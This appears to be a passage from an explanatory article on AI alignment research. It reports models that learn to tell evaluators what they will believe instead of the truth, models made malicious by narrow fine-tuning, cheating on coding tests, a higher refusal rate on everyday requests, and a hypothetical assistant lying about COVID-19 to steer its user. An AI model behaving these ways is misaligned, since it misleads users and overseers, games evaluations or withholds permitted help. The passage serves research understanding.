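More knowledge of the environment does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of reward. Improving the world model should reduce blunders, but if the reward model is wrong, it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, if a robot's reward model wrongly favours taking samples to the laundry, a better understanding of lifts helps it deliver them there sooner.

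The theorems about causal models do not rule this out, because they take the agent's utility as given and do not show whether training has given the agent the intended utility.

### Training an agent to report what it knows

One possible safeguard is to ask the agent what it knows, such as whether a program it wrote contains a hidden fault. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can guarantee an honest answer when the developers cannot check it. The paper's co-authors include Richens and Everitt, and it adapts their earlier condition. It calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal, meaning it has zero regret, under every distribution shift in its environment.

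The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the agent considers most probable. It proves that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable agent that observes enough to work out the truth. Rewarding correct answers therefore encourages honesty, provided the developers know which answers are correct.

Suppose an agent learns to judge whether programs contain bugs by training on 1,000 programs, and a human engineer marks its answers. An honest agent gives its own best judgement, while an "evaluation simulator" gives whatever answer the engineer would believe.

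| The engineer's marking in training | Honest agent's score | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses one type of bug, present in 20 programs | 980 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the agent can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is a simulator in this case. In the first row, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator. The difference appears only later, when a program contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent reports the bug, while the simulator says the program is fine.

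If the engineer's marks define the reward, an agent with zero regret in every environment has to repeat the engineer's mistakes in all of them. Getting better at earning that reward would make the agent's answers less honest wherever the engineer is wrong.

A more general lemma in the paper covers cases like CoinRun. It applies when two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but require very different behaviour elsewhere. If a training method accepts any agent that is optimal in training, it may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

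The theorem shows only that training cannot guarantee honesty when it selects agents by their behaviour and does not favour any among those that are equally capable in training. Real training always has some inductive bias, which could favour honesty or work against it. Developers could also use interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to select for honesty directly.

The paper also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. The theorem about learnable mistakes inherits the limits of Richens and Everitt's original proofs. Without shared variables, honesty would probably be harder to guarantee, because an agent may have no variable corresponding to the one it is asked about.

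### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour far beyond them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical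 acts. A model fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Wrong answers in every field caused misalignment, but correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

The effect persists in newer models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, over 40% of its answers were misaligned.

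The training data here fit both "give bad advice about cars" and "be a malicious character". Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a character by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which revealed a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The web documents most closely associated with these features included stories about villains and domination.

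Emergent misalignment is not a pure case of goal misgeneralisation, because the training examples were bad. But the models still seem capable of behaving well, in Shah and colleagues' sense that they can be quickly tuned to do so. Wang and colleagues completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with only 200 harmless examples.

The spread is also avoidable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on harmful advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18%. The ordinary conversations may have worked like the randomly placed coins, by showing the models cases in which the narrow and broad explanations predict different behaviour.

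### Does good behaviour spread too?

If a few bad examples can change a model's general character, good ones may do the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields and rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty about uncertainty and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

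The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and helpfulness, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers then limited the special conversations to health, and that model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, though it still cheated often.

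The researchers checked several other explanations. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the choice of reward mattered. The trained model refused more requests (2.7% of everyday ones, compared with 1.5%), but it still did better when they counted only requests that both models answered. It also won 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user data, though by a smaller average margin of 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise tests.

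They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less in the model with the earlier training. But the comparison model in this test had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of it might have given similar protection.

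### Does understanding people lead to doing what they want?

These results support a more optimistic view of general AI. An agent that does well in many environments has to understand people, including what they mean by their instructions. CoinRun's agent had no concept of what its designers wanted, so "run right" was the easier goal to learn. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about human intentions, which may make the intended goal easier to learn than a substitute.

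Newer and more capable models behave better on some tests. OpenAI's scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness of recent models. Training on explanations also seems to help. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model behaved better in new tests after training on documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour than after training on examples alone.

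But newer models differ in their alignment training as well as their understanding, so the rising scores do not show which was responsible. If general understanding were the main cause, we might also expect a model that does well on one alignment test to do well on most others. Across OpenAI's models, the average correlation between such tests was 0.107, which is above chance but weak.

A model can also understand what someone wants without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she would prefer a video call, but it persuades her to go to a restaurant by telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID-19. Better understanding makes this assistant more persuasive, but may also make its deception easier to detect. A model that deceives people must have some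 information that its behaviour is unwanted, and interpretability tools might find that information.

Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that alignment methods developed for plain language models are unlikely to carry over to agents that use tools. It cites an experiment in which standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. The usual size of this difference is unclear.

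OpenAI's researchers warn that models that appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be reliably aligned in use. Distribution shift could explain this, but so could a fault that developers missed in training.
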